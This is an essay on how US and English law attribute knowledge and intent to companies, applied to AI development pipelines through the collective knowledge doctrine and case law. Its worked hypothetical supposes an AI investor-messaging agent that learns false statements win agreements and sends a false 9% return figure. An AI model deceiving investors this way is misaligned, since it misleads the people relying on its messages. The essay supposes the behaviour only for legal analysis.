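# Attributing Knowledge and Intent across AI Development and Deployment Pipelines

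## Who builds and runs an AI system, and what the law means by knowledge and intent

Most crimes, and some civil wrongs, require a particular state of mind. For example, to convict someone under England's Perjury Act 1911, a prosecutor has to prove that the witness knew the statement was false or believed it to be untrue. Lawyers call this requirement mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". It works reasonably well for one person acting alone. It is harder to apply to a company, which has no mind of its own, so courts have to attribute to it the states of mind of people who work there.

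AI systems strain that arrangement further. Different people usually train a model, test it, adapt it to a task and deploy it, often in different companies, and each learns something the others do not. A harmful output can then depend on several facts when no one person knew all of them. For example, one engineer knows that a certain kind of training makes a model less truthful. Another engineer, unaware of the problem, trains the model that way, and a manager elsewhere makes it available to thousands of customers. Each can honestly say they did not know what would happen. US and English law take different starting positions on whether a court may combine their knowledge and whether it matters that they work for different employers.

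### The pipeline

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat the supply chain as a network of organisations connected by links that matter to the development or deployment of AI. An organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 actors. The count leans towards the big providers, misses private deals, and falls to 4,520 once they filter out names that rarely appear. Even on the smaller count, relevant knowledge could be held by many different organisations. The word "chain" is slightly misleading, since one company may sell cloud computing, train models and run applications, which puts it upstream in one deal and downstream in another.

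The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps, from collecting data to monitoring a finished system. In practice, projects return to earlier steps, and one company may carry out several.

Building an AI system starts with data suppliers, who collect text, images and recordings and pay people to label them. Suppliers know where the material came from, what instructions the labellers followed and what was thrown out. They decide what counts as a good example, but they seldom know which products their choices will affect.

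A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pretrains a model, which means adjusting it on an enormous body of general data until it can produce useful text, images or code. The developer chooses the model's size, the mix of data and the terms on which other firms may use the model. Its staff learn a lot about the model's general capabilities but little about how a particular customer will use it.

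Evaluation produces the facts likely to matter most in a later dispute. Testers, either at the developer or at a specialist firm, give the model sets of tasks and measure how often it fails. They choose what to measure and under which conditions, so their findings tend to be conditional. For example, they may find that the model makes more errors if somebody trains it in a particular way or connects it to a particular tool. Somebody else, possibly at another company, knows whether that has happened.

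Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a specific job. The fine-tuner decides which behaviour to strengthen by choosing new examples or a reward, which is a score the model is trained to increase. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as co-creation, in which the upstream provider supplies the model and computing infrastructure while the downstream firm supplies specialist data and expertise. Its example is two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data to make assistants for attorneys. In such a deal, the provider may know the model's failure rates while the fine-tuner knows which behaviour the new data reinforce.

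An integrator builds the software around the model. It connects the model to a customer database or an email account, writes the model's standing instructions, and decides whether a person must approve an output before it goes out. The approval decision matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with little or no human review of each step. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. An integrator can therefore know exactly which powers an agent has without knowing how it will use them.

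Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. (Reed and colleagues call that organisation the user, and keep "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts the model.) The deployer knows who is affected by the system, how many of them there are and what they stand to lose. It decides how much checking to pay for, but may know very little about where the model failed in tests.

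Once the system is running, somebody ought to monitor it by reading samples of its output and counting complaints. Whoever does so learns what the system actually did, not just what the tests suggested it would do. The deployer, the integrator or an outside service firm may do this monitoring, or nobody may do it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists monitoring, along with fine-tuning and data processing, among the services that intermediaries now sell.

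The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor obtains a general model from its developer and fine-tunes it on data that the provider has prepared with help from a specialist data firm. A software company then builds the program around the model, so five organisations are involved before the system is used on patients. The provider can switch the system off but had little control over its design. The data firm has no contact with patients, but its choices may have shaped the diagnoses considerably.

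Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge about risks doesn't travel down the chain with the product. A company may keep what it knows to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality, it may create a risk without noticing, or the risk may come from the interaction of several companies' work and only show up in use. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) similarly warns that suppliers' separate risks can affect the final system in ways that are hard to deduce.

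These situations differ for a court that wants to combine what people knew. If a company kept a test result secret, there is a fact to find and a person who knew it. If nobody noticed the risk, the court has no knowledge of it to combine, however generous the legal rule. Interaction is awkward because each person may know a true fact that looks harmless, and the danger appears only when someone puts the facts together.

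### Four states of mind

American states write their own criminal codes, but many borrow from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Congress never adopted it for federal crimes. England has no equivalent code. Its definitions come from statutes and decided cases, and *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for judges to explain to juries. Both systems recognise intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, though they define them slightly differently.

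**Intent.** Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts "purposely", its term for intentionally, when it is their conscious object to engage in the conduct or cause the result. Similarly, in English law, someone who acts in order to bring about a result intends it, even if the chance of success is small. But an English jury can sometimes find intent even when the result was not the person's aim. Suppose a man pours paraffin through a letterbox and lights it, and says he only wanted to frighten the person inside. The jury may still find that he intended death or serious injury if one of those was a virtually certain consequence and he realised it. Under the Code, awareness that a result is "practically certain" amounts to knowledge, not purpose, so the same state of mind can support a finding of intent in England but only a finding of knowledge in a state that follows the Code.

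Under the Code, a person knows a fact or circumstance if they are aware that it exists. Awareness of a high probability that it exists is also enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not. The English definition is stricter as worded. In *Saik*, a conspiracy case, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that knowledge means true belief and that courts should not loosen that definition, so suspicion alone is not enough.

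English judges do allow one exception, called wilful blindness. A person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it may count as knowing it. Judges distinguish this from constructive knowledge, where a person fails to make the inquiries that a reasonable and prudent person would have made. Constructive knowledge may show negligence, but it is not enough for an offence that requires actual knowledge. The difference is easy to miss when a large organisation is on trial, because the claim that it had the information and should have worked out the truth sounds much like the claim that it knew.

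**Recklessness** requires, in both systems, that the person actually saw the risk. Under the Code, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Under the English test, from the House of Lords decision in *R v G* (2003), the defendant must have been aware of a risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew about. The risk can be of any size, and Maddison and colleagues advise judges that they need not qualify the word "risk" at all.

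That reference to circumstances the defendant knew about matters a great deal when several people share a project, because each may know different facts. Sending out unchecked messages might be a sensible risk given what the sales manager knows but an absurd one given what the test engineer knows. If a court judges each separately, the manager's decision may seem reasonable, and the engineer did not decide to send anything.

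**Negligence.** Negligence depends on what the person should have seen rather than what they did see. The Code still requires a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. According to the Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an English crime of negligence consists of failing to meet a required standard and has no mental element. Civil negligence is separate and requires a duty of care owed by the defendant, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach.

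*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that the standard of care in American civil cases is that of a reasonable person in like circumstances. One of its examples is the 1837 English case *Vaughan v Menlove*, in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it, and the hay caught fire. The court rejected his defence that he had used his own best judgment, because that judgment was poor.

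The Code ranks the four states of mind, so proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies one of recklessness. A single offence may also require different states of mind about different things. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, for example, covers a person who makes a false statement, knowing that it is false or being reckless about whether it is, and who either intends it to induce someone to enter an agreement or is reckless about whether it will. A prosecutor has to prove the person's state of mind about the falsehood and about the inducement separately, and the evidence on each may come from a different person.

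### Attribution and aggregation

Attribution means treating one person's act or state of mind as that of a company. For example, when a director tells a bank something the director knows is false, the court treats that knowledge as the company's. Legal systems disagree, sometimes sharply, about how senior the person has to be, but attribution still requires one person who has the complete guilty state of mind.

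Aggregation means combining facts that different people know, none of whom knows them all, and treating the company as knowing all of them. No individual has a guilty mind in this case. Some US courts accept a version of aggregation called the collective knowledge doctrine.

Aggregation has two steps. A court first pools the facts, then treats the company as having drawn the conclusion they point to. The second step gets less attention than it should. A person can know three facts for years without putting them together, and under the English definition of knowledge as true belief, that person does not know the conclusion because they have never believed it. A court that attributes the conclusion to a company, as well as the facts, may therefore be holding the company to a stricter standard than it would a person.

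### The investor-messages example

The numerical example below shows how this works. It adapts a scenario that the Law Commission used to ask whether a company can know about, or be reckless about, a statement that none of its people read. In that scenario, a company leaves all its investor communications to an AI system, which sends false statements after learning that they win more agreements. The four employees and all the figures in the example are invented.

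| Employee | What the employee knows | Employer in version one | Employer in version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In tests, 2% of the model's messages contained a false factual claim. The rate rose to 11% when training rewarded the model for persuading. | The company | The model developer |
| B | B fine-tuned this model with signed agreements as the measure of success, and ran no truthfulness test. | The company | The fine-tuner |
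| C | The agent sends investors 5,000 messages a month, and nobody checks them. | The company | The deployer |
| D | The fund returned 4%. | The company | The deployer |

One day the agent sends an investor a message that gives the fund's return as 9%. No employee of any company reads it before it goes out.

If A, B and C had pooled what they knew, they could have predicted something like this. A knew the two error rates. B could confirm that the higher rate applied, because rewarding signed agreements rewards persuasion. C knew the message volume and that no reviewer would catch the errors. Together, these facts give an expected 5,000 × 0.11 = 550 false messages a month, compared with 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 at the lower rate. If errors occur independently, the monthly total should fall within about 45 of 550 in nineteen months out of twenty.

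This estimate assumes that A's test messages resemble real messages to investors and that B's training affects the model roughly as A's test training did. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a careful engineer would want to check them.

A knows what would happen if someone rewarded the model for persuading, but doesn't know that anyone has, or how many messages go out. B knows about the reward but not its effect on truthfulness. C knows how many messages go out and might well suspect that a few contain mistakes, as anyone who has used these systems would, but has no basis for estimating 550, or even 100.

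No two of them could work out the answer either. A and B could work out the 11% rate, but not how many messages it applied to or whether a reviewer checked them first. A and C could narrow the answer to 100 or 550, but could not tell which was right. B and C would know the volume and the training method, but not the error rate.

D's fact contributes nothing to the estimate of 550, but it is the only one that shows the 9% figure to be false. D could use it only by seeing the message, which D never does. So even if all four employees pooled what they know, they could say that hundreds of messages a month would be false, but not that this one was. Any single message has an 11% chance of containing a false claim, and over a month it is practically certain that some messages will. An offence that requires knowledge of a particular false statement would draw on different parts of that evidence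 than one that requires awareness of a risk.

Nobody did the multiplication in either version. In version one, a court that attributed every employee's knowledge to the employer would find all four facts within one company, and would only have to decide whether it could combine them. In version two, under the same rule, the developer would know only the error rates, the fine-tuner only the reward, and the deployer only the message volume and the fund's true return, so no single company would know all the facts needed to calculate 550.

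## How US law adds together what different employees know

### One employee with the whole guilty mind

American courts normally use respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") to hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees and agents commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. This was already an old rule of civil law when the Supreme Court, in *New York Cent. R. R. v. United States* (1909), applied it to a crime that required knowledge and intent.

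Prosecutors in that case accused a railroad's traffic managers of paying secret rebates on sugar shipped from New York to Detroit. On one batch, the railroad allegedly refunded 5 of the 23 cents it charged per 100 pounds, and the claim came to $1,524.99, according to *N.Y. Cent. & Hudson River R.R. Co. v. United States*, PastPaperHero's summary for law students. The Court saw "every reason in public policy" to fine a corporation for the knowledge and intent of agents it had authorised to act.

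Those agents need not be managers. In *Steere Tank Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1964), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a jury instruction that a trucking company knew whatever its drivers learned in the course of their work. The drivers had falsified their logs so they could work more hours than the rules allowed and earn more. The court called the instruction technically correct but wrong for these facts, because the company would not have committed the offence if the drivers had lied only for their own benefit and nobody else at the company knew. It upheld the conviction anyway, because the man running the terminal knew about the false logs and the company was so short of trucks and drivers that it needed the extra hours.

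Respondeat superior is much less useful to a prosecutor when several employees each know part of the facts than when one employee knows them all. Diamantis (2019), a law professor at the University of Iowa, reports in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that most federal appeals courts apply respondeat superior, which requires "one single employee with all the knowledge needed for conviction". He worries that companies can exploit this by dividing information among employees so that none of them has all the required knowledge. A company can also divide knowledge this way unintentionally, just by giving different people different jobs.

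### The trucking cases

Starting in the 1950s, courts addressed this gap in a series of prosecutions of trucking companies. Federal rules limited drivers' hours and required a daily log, and the statute punished companies that broke the rules "knowingly and willfully". A driver who falsified a log knew it was false, but *Steere* shows why a prosecutor could not safely rely on the driver's knowledge. The knowledge of office staff was safer to rely on, but each of them had usually seen only part of the paperwork.

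In *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), the Tenth Circuit attributed the knowledge of two employees to their company. A jury had convicted the company on five counts of knowingly keeping false logs, and the judge had fined it $1,000 on each. One employee knew what the logs contained, and another knew what was in a separate set of reports that contradicted them. Nobody knew both, so nobody in the office had noticed the conflict.

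Yet the company won that appeal. The court reversed the conviction and returned the case for further proceedings, as Judge Pickett recounted when the case came back in 1953. The Fifth Circuit later cited the 1951 decision as holding that a negligent or accidental failure to require proper logs is not a crime. A leading authority for adding employees' knowledge together is therefore also authority for limiting how prosecutors can use that combined knowledge.

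The Eighth Circuit's *Riss & Company, Inc. v. United States* (1958) is harder to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of knowledge. The company's drivers had driven for 12 to 15½ hours in a day when the limit was 10, and had openly recorded this in their logs. A clerk in St. Louis was supposed to check the logs but reported none of the violations. The company also had patrol cars to check its drivers on the road, gave prizes for safe driving, and sent its best drivers on a course. No employee admitted having known about the violations at the time. The court upheld 14 convictions because "the means were present" for the company to detect them.

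In *Riss*, each log was enough by itself to show a violation, so the court had no need to combine what different employees knew. It held the company responsible for a fact that perhaps none of its office staff knew, which comes very close to constructive knowledge. The judges relied on the number of violations, which they thought showed conscious disregard or indifference rather than accident.

The District of Minnesota's *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.* (1971) is a clearer example. The company used about 300 drivers a day and received about 9,000 logs a month. Several logs recorded a driver as off duty or somewhere else when police cited him, usually for an overweight load. The company knew about the citations because it had paid fines or posted bail for the drivers, but different employees handled the citations and the logs. The company told a government inspector that policing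 the logs would cost too much. The court attributed each employee's knowledge to the company and found it guilty on the counts involving those logs, noting that the inspector had warned it about false logs in 1967.

In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974), Judge Dalton stated the rule more broadly. He wrote that a corporation is "considered to have acquired the collective knowledge of its employees" and is responsible for their failure to act on it. The company had explained its new sick-leave policy only by word of mouth. A driver who called in sick would get a letter recording an unexcused absence, and the drivers disputed whether the dispatcher had told them that a doctor's note would cancel it. Two drivers' wives reported that their husbands were ill. Each driver later called back, asked about the letter or had already heard of it from his wife, and went to work. One of them,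 Carlton Brown, drove 110 miles with an ear infection before he vomited and had to stop.

Dalton found the company guilty over Brown but not over the other driver, Loring Nail, even though the same dispatcher had taken the calls about both men. After Nail's incident and before Brown's, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters. The grievance did not mention Brown's ear. But in Dalton's view, the company had learned from it that its policy might be pushing sick drivers back to work, so it could no longer take a driver's request to return at face value when Brown called.

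These were regulatory offences with a penalty of $100. Intentional disregard of the rules, or plain indifference to them, was enough to count as acting "willfully", even without an evil purpose. A court may feel freer to stretch the idea of knowledge when the penalty is this small and nobody goes to prison.

### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

In the First Circuit case *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer named James McDonough regularly withdrew large amounts of cash from the bank's Prudential Branch. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks at the same time. Each check was for less than $10,000, but together they totaled more, and the teller gave him all the cash at once.

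Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government within 15 days. The bank reported none of these until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A willful failure to report was a felony if it formed part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

Prosecutors charged the bank with 36 such failures. The judge dismissed five counts because McDonough had taken cashier's checks instead of cash, and the jury convicted the bank on the other 31. Each felony carried a fine of up to $500,000, so the maximum was $15.5 million. According to the First Circuit, the actual fine was far lower. No one else was convicted, because the judge dismissed a conspiracy charge and the jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella.

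The bank argued that it had not known it had to report a withdrawal made with several small checks. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about the requirement if any one employee had learned of it within the scope of their job, which is ordinary respondeat superior. The judge added that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" from doing their jobs. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all.

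On appeal, the bank objected that this instruction allowed a jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing duties and operations into smaller parts, and that the sum of those parts is what the corporation knows about an operation. Because the bank had the structure "common to all large corporations", the court held that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary".

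It is debatable whether adding together different employees' knowledge was necessary. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed Wong, Murphy had the whole guilty state of mind on that occasion, and respondeat superior was enough to attribute it to the bank. There was also evidence that a project coordinator had sent branch managers and head tellers a memo about reporting multiple transactions in May 1983, and that a bank auditor had discussed the obligation with both head tellers.

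The jury may still have relied on aggregation. Wong described one deliberate omission, not 31, and the same jury acquitted Murphy of aiding and abetting the bank's failures. But the leading case on collective knowledge included quite good evidence that individual employees knew about the duty, so it is a poor test of what courts would do when no employee knows.

The jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully, and the judge allowed "flagrant organizational indifference" to count as willfulness. Later courts, in False Claims Act cases among others, considered the separate and more contested question of whether a company can have an intent that none of its employees has.

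### A weak reading and a strong reading

Saying that a company knows "the sum" of what its employees know leaves something out. Suppose, as Diamantis does in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, that someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. Do you have five dollars? You have all the information, but you don't know until you add it up. (You have $4.94.)

In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, a summary of the 2018 working paper *The Corporation and the Epistemologist*, Diamantis argues that courts switch between two versions of the collective knowledge doctrine without noticing. In the weak version, if one employee knows A, another knows B and a third knows C, the company knows each of A, B and C, but nothing further. In the strong version, the company also knows what follows from A, B and C together.

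His example is a bank where a teller at each of two branches knows that a customer withdrew $5,500 there, and a third employee knows that cash transactions totalling over $10,000 must be reported. The same customer made both withdrawals. On the weak reading, the bank knows only the three facts its employees know, while on the strong reading it also knows that it has to file a report.

The strong reading fits what epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, calls distributed knowledge. This is what the employees could work out if they pooled everything they knew and reasoned perfectly. In epistemic logic, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the person cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every situation that no member can rule out. In symbols, the group has distributed knowledge of p when p is true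 everywhere in K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ, where Kᵢ is the set of situations that employee i cannot rule out.

In a small version of the bank example, everyone knows that one customer made two withdrawals on the same day at different branches. Each was for either $3,000 or $5,500, and the reporting threshold is either $10,000 or $20,000. The bank has to report in only one of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations, where both withdrawals were $5,500 and the threshold is $10,000.

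The first teller knows that the first withdrawal was $5,500, which leaves four possible situations. The second teller knows that the second withdrawal was $5,500, and a compliance officer knows only that the threshold is $10,000. Each of them is also left with four situations, but the three lists differ. Any two employees could narrow the possibilities to two by sharing what they know, but the bank would have to report in only one of those. Only one situation is on all three lists. In that situation the withdrawals total $11,000, so the three employees have distributed knowledge that the bank must report, although none of them knows it individually.

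Pooling employees' knowledge cannot supply a fact that none of them has. In Diamantis's version, the person at the second branch "happens to be the same customer". If neither teller took a name or an account number, the pooled facts are consistent with two strangers each withdrawing $5,500, and there is no distributed knowledge of any duty to report. This would matter in a real case because the Treasury's rule, as amended in April 1987, required banks to treat several transactions in a day as one only if the bank "has knowledge" that they were by or on behalf of the same person.

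The jury instruction in *Bank of New England* supports both readings. The sentence about facets A, B and C fits the weak reading. But the judge then told the jury that the bank knew of the requirement if the sum of what separate employees knew "amounted to knowledge that such a requirement existed". That could mean only that someone who knows every part of a rule knows the rule, or it could mean that the bank knew whatever a person could have concluded from the parts.

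The trucking decisions make sense only on the strong reading. In *Sawyer*, one employee knew that a log listed the driver as off duty, and another knew that police had stopped him on the road. The offence concerned false logs, but neither employee knew that the log was false. *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* goes beyond distributed knowledge in the logician's sense, because what the company's employees knew did not strictly rule out that Brown felt better three hours later. Dalton drew a probable conclusion from pooled facts, as courts routinely do when they decide what happened, but he also treated that conclusion as something the company had known.

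### Too little, or too much

Diamantis calls the weak reading "entirely toothless". If an offence requires knowledge of D, which follows from A, B and C together, a company that knows A, B and C separately is hardly worse off under it than under respondeat superior.

The weak reading can affect whether a company is liable when an offence lists the facts that a defendant must know. Suppose a statute punished anyone who sold a product knowing that it contained a certain chemical and knowing that the buyer was a child. The company's chemist knows about the chemical, and the shop assistant knows the buyer's age. Under the weak reading, the company knows both facts, with no inference needed. It would escape liability under a rule that required one employee to have the complete state of mind. The weak reading makes no difference when the offence depends on a conclusion that somebody had to draw.

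The strong reading has the opposite problem, because an unlimited number of conclusions follow from any set of facts and nobody knows them all. For example, a person who knows a 600-digit number does not normally know its prime factors, even though they follow from it by arithmetic. Logicians call the assumption that people know every consequence of what they know "logical omniscience", and it is widely regarded as a defect of the standard models of knowledge, even when they describe only one person. It would be absurd to apply it to a company with 10,000 employees. Diamantis adds that judges who recite the weak version while applying the strong one may not realise that they are choosing which conclusions to attribute. For a company trying to obey the law, uncertainty about which conclusions a court will attribute to it could be nearly as bad as being treated as omniscient.

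Critics also argue that the strong reading punishes companies for carelessness by treating it as knowledge. Diamantis quotes Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who warned in 1997 that the rule could "punish a company for its negligence", and Martin Weinstein and Patricia Bennett Ball, who made a similar complaint about *Bank of New England* in 1994. A federal court in Pennsylvania feared that attributing every employee's knowledge to the company, from the chief executive's to the newest recruit's, "would likely paralyze a corporation". That objection also applies to the weak reading, since it concerns the number of facts attributed to the company as much as the inferences drawn from them.

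One decent reply is that someone at the company decided to send the logs to one office and the citations to another, and the company benefits from dividing the work that way. In *Steere*, the logs went to Albuquerque, while receipts from Colorado's ports of entry, which recorded where the drivers had really been, went to Dallas. A government inspector compared about 300 of these receipts with the logs and found 125 false logs by 35 drivers, and the company could have made the same comparison. If a company can escape liability because its offices never compared records, it also has a reason to keep them from doing so.

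Prosecutors also sometimes have to prove more than knowledge. The *Bank of New England* jury had to find willfulness as well, and the *Sawyer* court relied partly on an earlier warning. Such a requirement can protect a company that was merely disorganised and failed to connect what its employees knew. It gives no protection where a statute requires only knowledge, and little where a court accepts indifference as willfulness and infers the indifference from that same failure.

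Diamantis points out that the problem of omniscience also arises with individuals. It would be silly to treat a person as knowing none or all of the consequences of what they know, and courts convict individuals without a theory of exactly where the line falls. But a judge or jury deciding what one person concluded can look at that person's behaviour. When the facts are split among three people, there may be no moment at which anyone could have drawn the conclusion, and so no behaviour to examine.

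The strong reading has mixed effects on incentives. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis notes that an internal audit can give a company the knowledge that makes otherwise lawful conduct a crime, so the company may be safer not looking. The strong reading weakens that incentive because it treats the company as knowing the obvious conclusion whether or not anyone draws it. But it may also lead companies to overspend on compliance, where spending is already high. He reports that JPMorgan alone has three times as many compliance officers as the FBI has agents.

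The strong reading seems easiest to defend when the inference is short and connecting the facts was, or plainly should have been, somebody's job. Comparing a log with a traffic citation passes that test. Diamantis proposes a more developed test based on what it would have cost the company to connect the facts and whether similar companies do so. Few courts have adopted the collective knowledge doctrine in any form since *Bank of New England*, so a prosecutor who relies on it today would first have to persuade most judges to accept it.

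### Adding up the investor messages

In version one of the investor-messages example, A, B, C and D all work for the same company, and each learned their fact on the job. A court that accepted the collective knowledge doctrine could therefore pool all four facts. Its possible findings would then depend on how it read the doctrine.

| Proposition | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding persuasion raised the false-claim rate in tests from 2% to 11% | Yes, from A | Yes |
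| B trained this model to win signed agreements and did not test its truthfulness | Yes, from B | Yes |
| The agent sends 5,000 messages a month and nobody checks them | Yes, from C | Yes |
| The fund returned 4% | Yes, from D | Yes |
| Some messages each month will contain a false claim | No | Yes, from A and C |
| About 550 messages a month will contain a false claim | No | Yes, from A, B and C, with two assumptions |
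| The message that gave the return as 9% was false | No | No |

Under the weak reading, the prosecutor has four true statements, none of which is incriminating. A company may lawfully know that a certain kind of training makes a model less truthful, just as a carmaker may know the speed at which its tyres fail.

Under the strong reading, the result depends heavily on what the prosecutor tries to prove. A's and C's facts are enough to show that the company knew some messages would be false. Even at the lower error rate of 2%, the chance that a month with 5,000 messages has no false ones is 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁴, if errors occur independently. Such a month is still logically possible, so this is not strictly distributed knowledge, but a court is very unlikely to care about so remote a possibility.

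B's fact matters only for the figure of 550, which the defence would have more grounds to challenge. The calculation rests on two assumptions, about A's test messages and B's training, and none of the four employees knows that either is true. If a court required distributed knowledge in the exact sense, the figure would fail for the same reason as the two withdrawals with no name attached. If the court reasoned as Dalton did in *T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, it could probably accept the estimate, perhaps after hearing from an expert.

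That finding could matter even for an offence that requires only recklessness. Pooling what employees knew would establish awareness of the risk, but it would not show that anyone chose to ignore it.

Neither reading covers the 9% message, because none of the four knows its contents. The message is presumably stored in the company's files, so a prosecutor might turn to *Riss*, where the company had failed to act on logs that showed violations. But in *Riss* a regulation made the company responsible for its drivers' hours, and a particular clerk had the job of checking the logs, whereas here the company gave nobody the job of reading the messages. If D had read the message before it went out, D would have known it was false, and a prosecutor could have attributed that knowledge to the company without combining it with what other employees knew.

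## Why US courts rarely let added knowledge prove intent

Knowing that a statement is false is different from intending to deceive someone with it. A proofreader may notice that a brochure overstates a fund's return and report the error, only for the marketing team to print it anyway. The proofreader had no wish to mislead anyone. Fraud and many other serious offences also require what American lawyers call specific intent, which means aiming at a particular result, such as cheating an investor.

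When one person is involved, knowledge is often good evidence of intent. If a salesman knows that a fund returned 4% and writes 9%, a jury will probably conclude that he meant to deceive, because he knew the truth when he chose what to write. But suppose he honestly believes the figure is 9%, and an accountant at the same company knows it is 4%. A court can add their knowledge together and say that the company knew the truth, but neither of them meant to deceive, since the salesman believed the figure he wrote and the accountant had no part in choosing it.

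Collective intent would mean finding that the company intended the fraud anyway. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, report that courts have generally rejected this step. All three work at Covington & Burling, a law firm that defends companies, so they have a professional interest in that conclusion. The reason they give for the rejection is that a company could otherwise be guilty with a less blameworthy state of mind than the law requires of a person.

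Some legal terms describe states of mind between plain knowledge and specific intent. "Willfully" can mean deliberately breaking a known law or, as in the trucking cases, being plainly indifferent to it. "Scienter" usually means the guilty state of mind in a fraud suit, and it often includes recklessness. Courts have also mostly refused to establish these states of mind by adding together what several innocent people knew.

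### A misread bond and a suitcase of cash

An early statement of the rule came from a dispute over one badly worded sentence. In June 1985, a Standard & Poor's reference work described Pan American Airways bonds that holders could convert into shares. According to the description, holders who converted would get no extra payment for interest, except on bonds "called for redemption after record date and before interest date". The Florida broker First Equity and two of its clients took this to mean that they would receive interest if the airline called in the bonds between August 15 and September 1. They kept their bonds, bought more, and later sued for fraud, claiming that the error had cost them money.

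In the Southern District of New York's *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* (1988), Judge Mukasey required the investors to show that the publisher either knew the description was false or had serious doubts about it. They had no such evidence about any one employee. Instead, they argued that the company had published the sentence recklessly because its staff understood it in different ways. Two employees had allegedly told First Equity by telephone that Pan Am would pay the interest, while others thought it would not.

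Mukasey accepted that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but he ruled that it has a culpable state of mind only if at least one employee does. This seems right on the facts, because if one employee is sure the answer is yes and another is sure it is no, neither has any doubt to attribute to the company.

His example was *Kern Oil v. Tenneco Oil* (1986), in which a buyer's accountants knew what it had paid and its lawyers knew the maximum price under the contract. The Ninth Circuit refused to find that the buyer had knowingly and voluntarily overpaid. Two years after *First Equity*, a judge in Pennsylvania cited *Kern Oil* as authority for adding employees' knowledge together. Both judges can be right if the weak reading of collective knowledge applies. On that reading, the buyer knew both figures but did not know that one was higher than the other, because nobody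 had compared them.

The Pennsylvania judge was ruling in the case of a New York bank. A jury had convicted the bank of conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by filing false reports of cash transactions. An undercover agent had carried $81,695 into the bank in a suitcase, deposited it in a Yugoslavian company's account and withdrawn $76,350 as a cashier's check. The agent's associate, Hubert Cole, filled in the bank's reports himself and kept the agent's name off them.

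In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990), in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the jury acquitted the bank's chairman, Vinko Mir. The bank then argued that the case against it failed because he was the only employee who might have had the required intent. Judge DuBois wrote in a footnote that a company acquires its employees' collective knowledge but that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". At least one agent of the bank had to have intended to join the conspiracy.

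He found enough evidence against four of them: Mir, the president, a vice-president and the accounting supervisor, who had signed the forms as if he had prepared them himself. The evidence against Mir still counted despite his acquittal, because juries sometimes acquit out of leniency. On one recording, Mir told the undercover agent that regulators would probably question low-level employees, who would know nothing about the transactions. Mir evidently understood how useful divided knowledge could be to a bank, but the prosecutors did not need a theory of collective intent to deal with this because they had recorded him saying it.

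### Two sets of conflicts of interest

The False Claims Act punishes people and companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue under it on the government's behalf. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. One might therefore expect courts to combine employees' knowledge more readily under the Act than in a fraud prosecution.

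The Fourth Circuit's *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003) concerned a nuclear site in South Carolina. Westinghouse ran much of the site for the Department of Energy and needed the department's approval to hire a firm to train staff. The manager in charge, James Smith, relied heavily on Michael Kirkpatrick, an employee of General Physics, one of the bidders. Kirkpatrick helped write confidential papers about the contract and also helped General Physics with its bid.

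General Physics certified that it had no conflict of interest. William Bowers, a purchasing specialist at Westinghouse, passed the certificate to the department, which eventually paid more than $9 million for the work. Edwin Harrison, a vice-president of General Physics who had refused to approve the certificate, later sued Westinghouse as a whistleblower.

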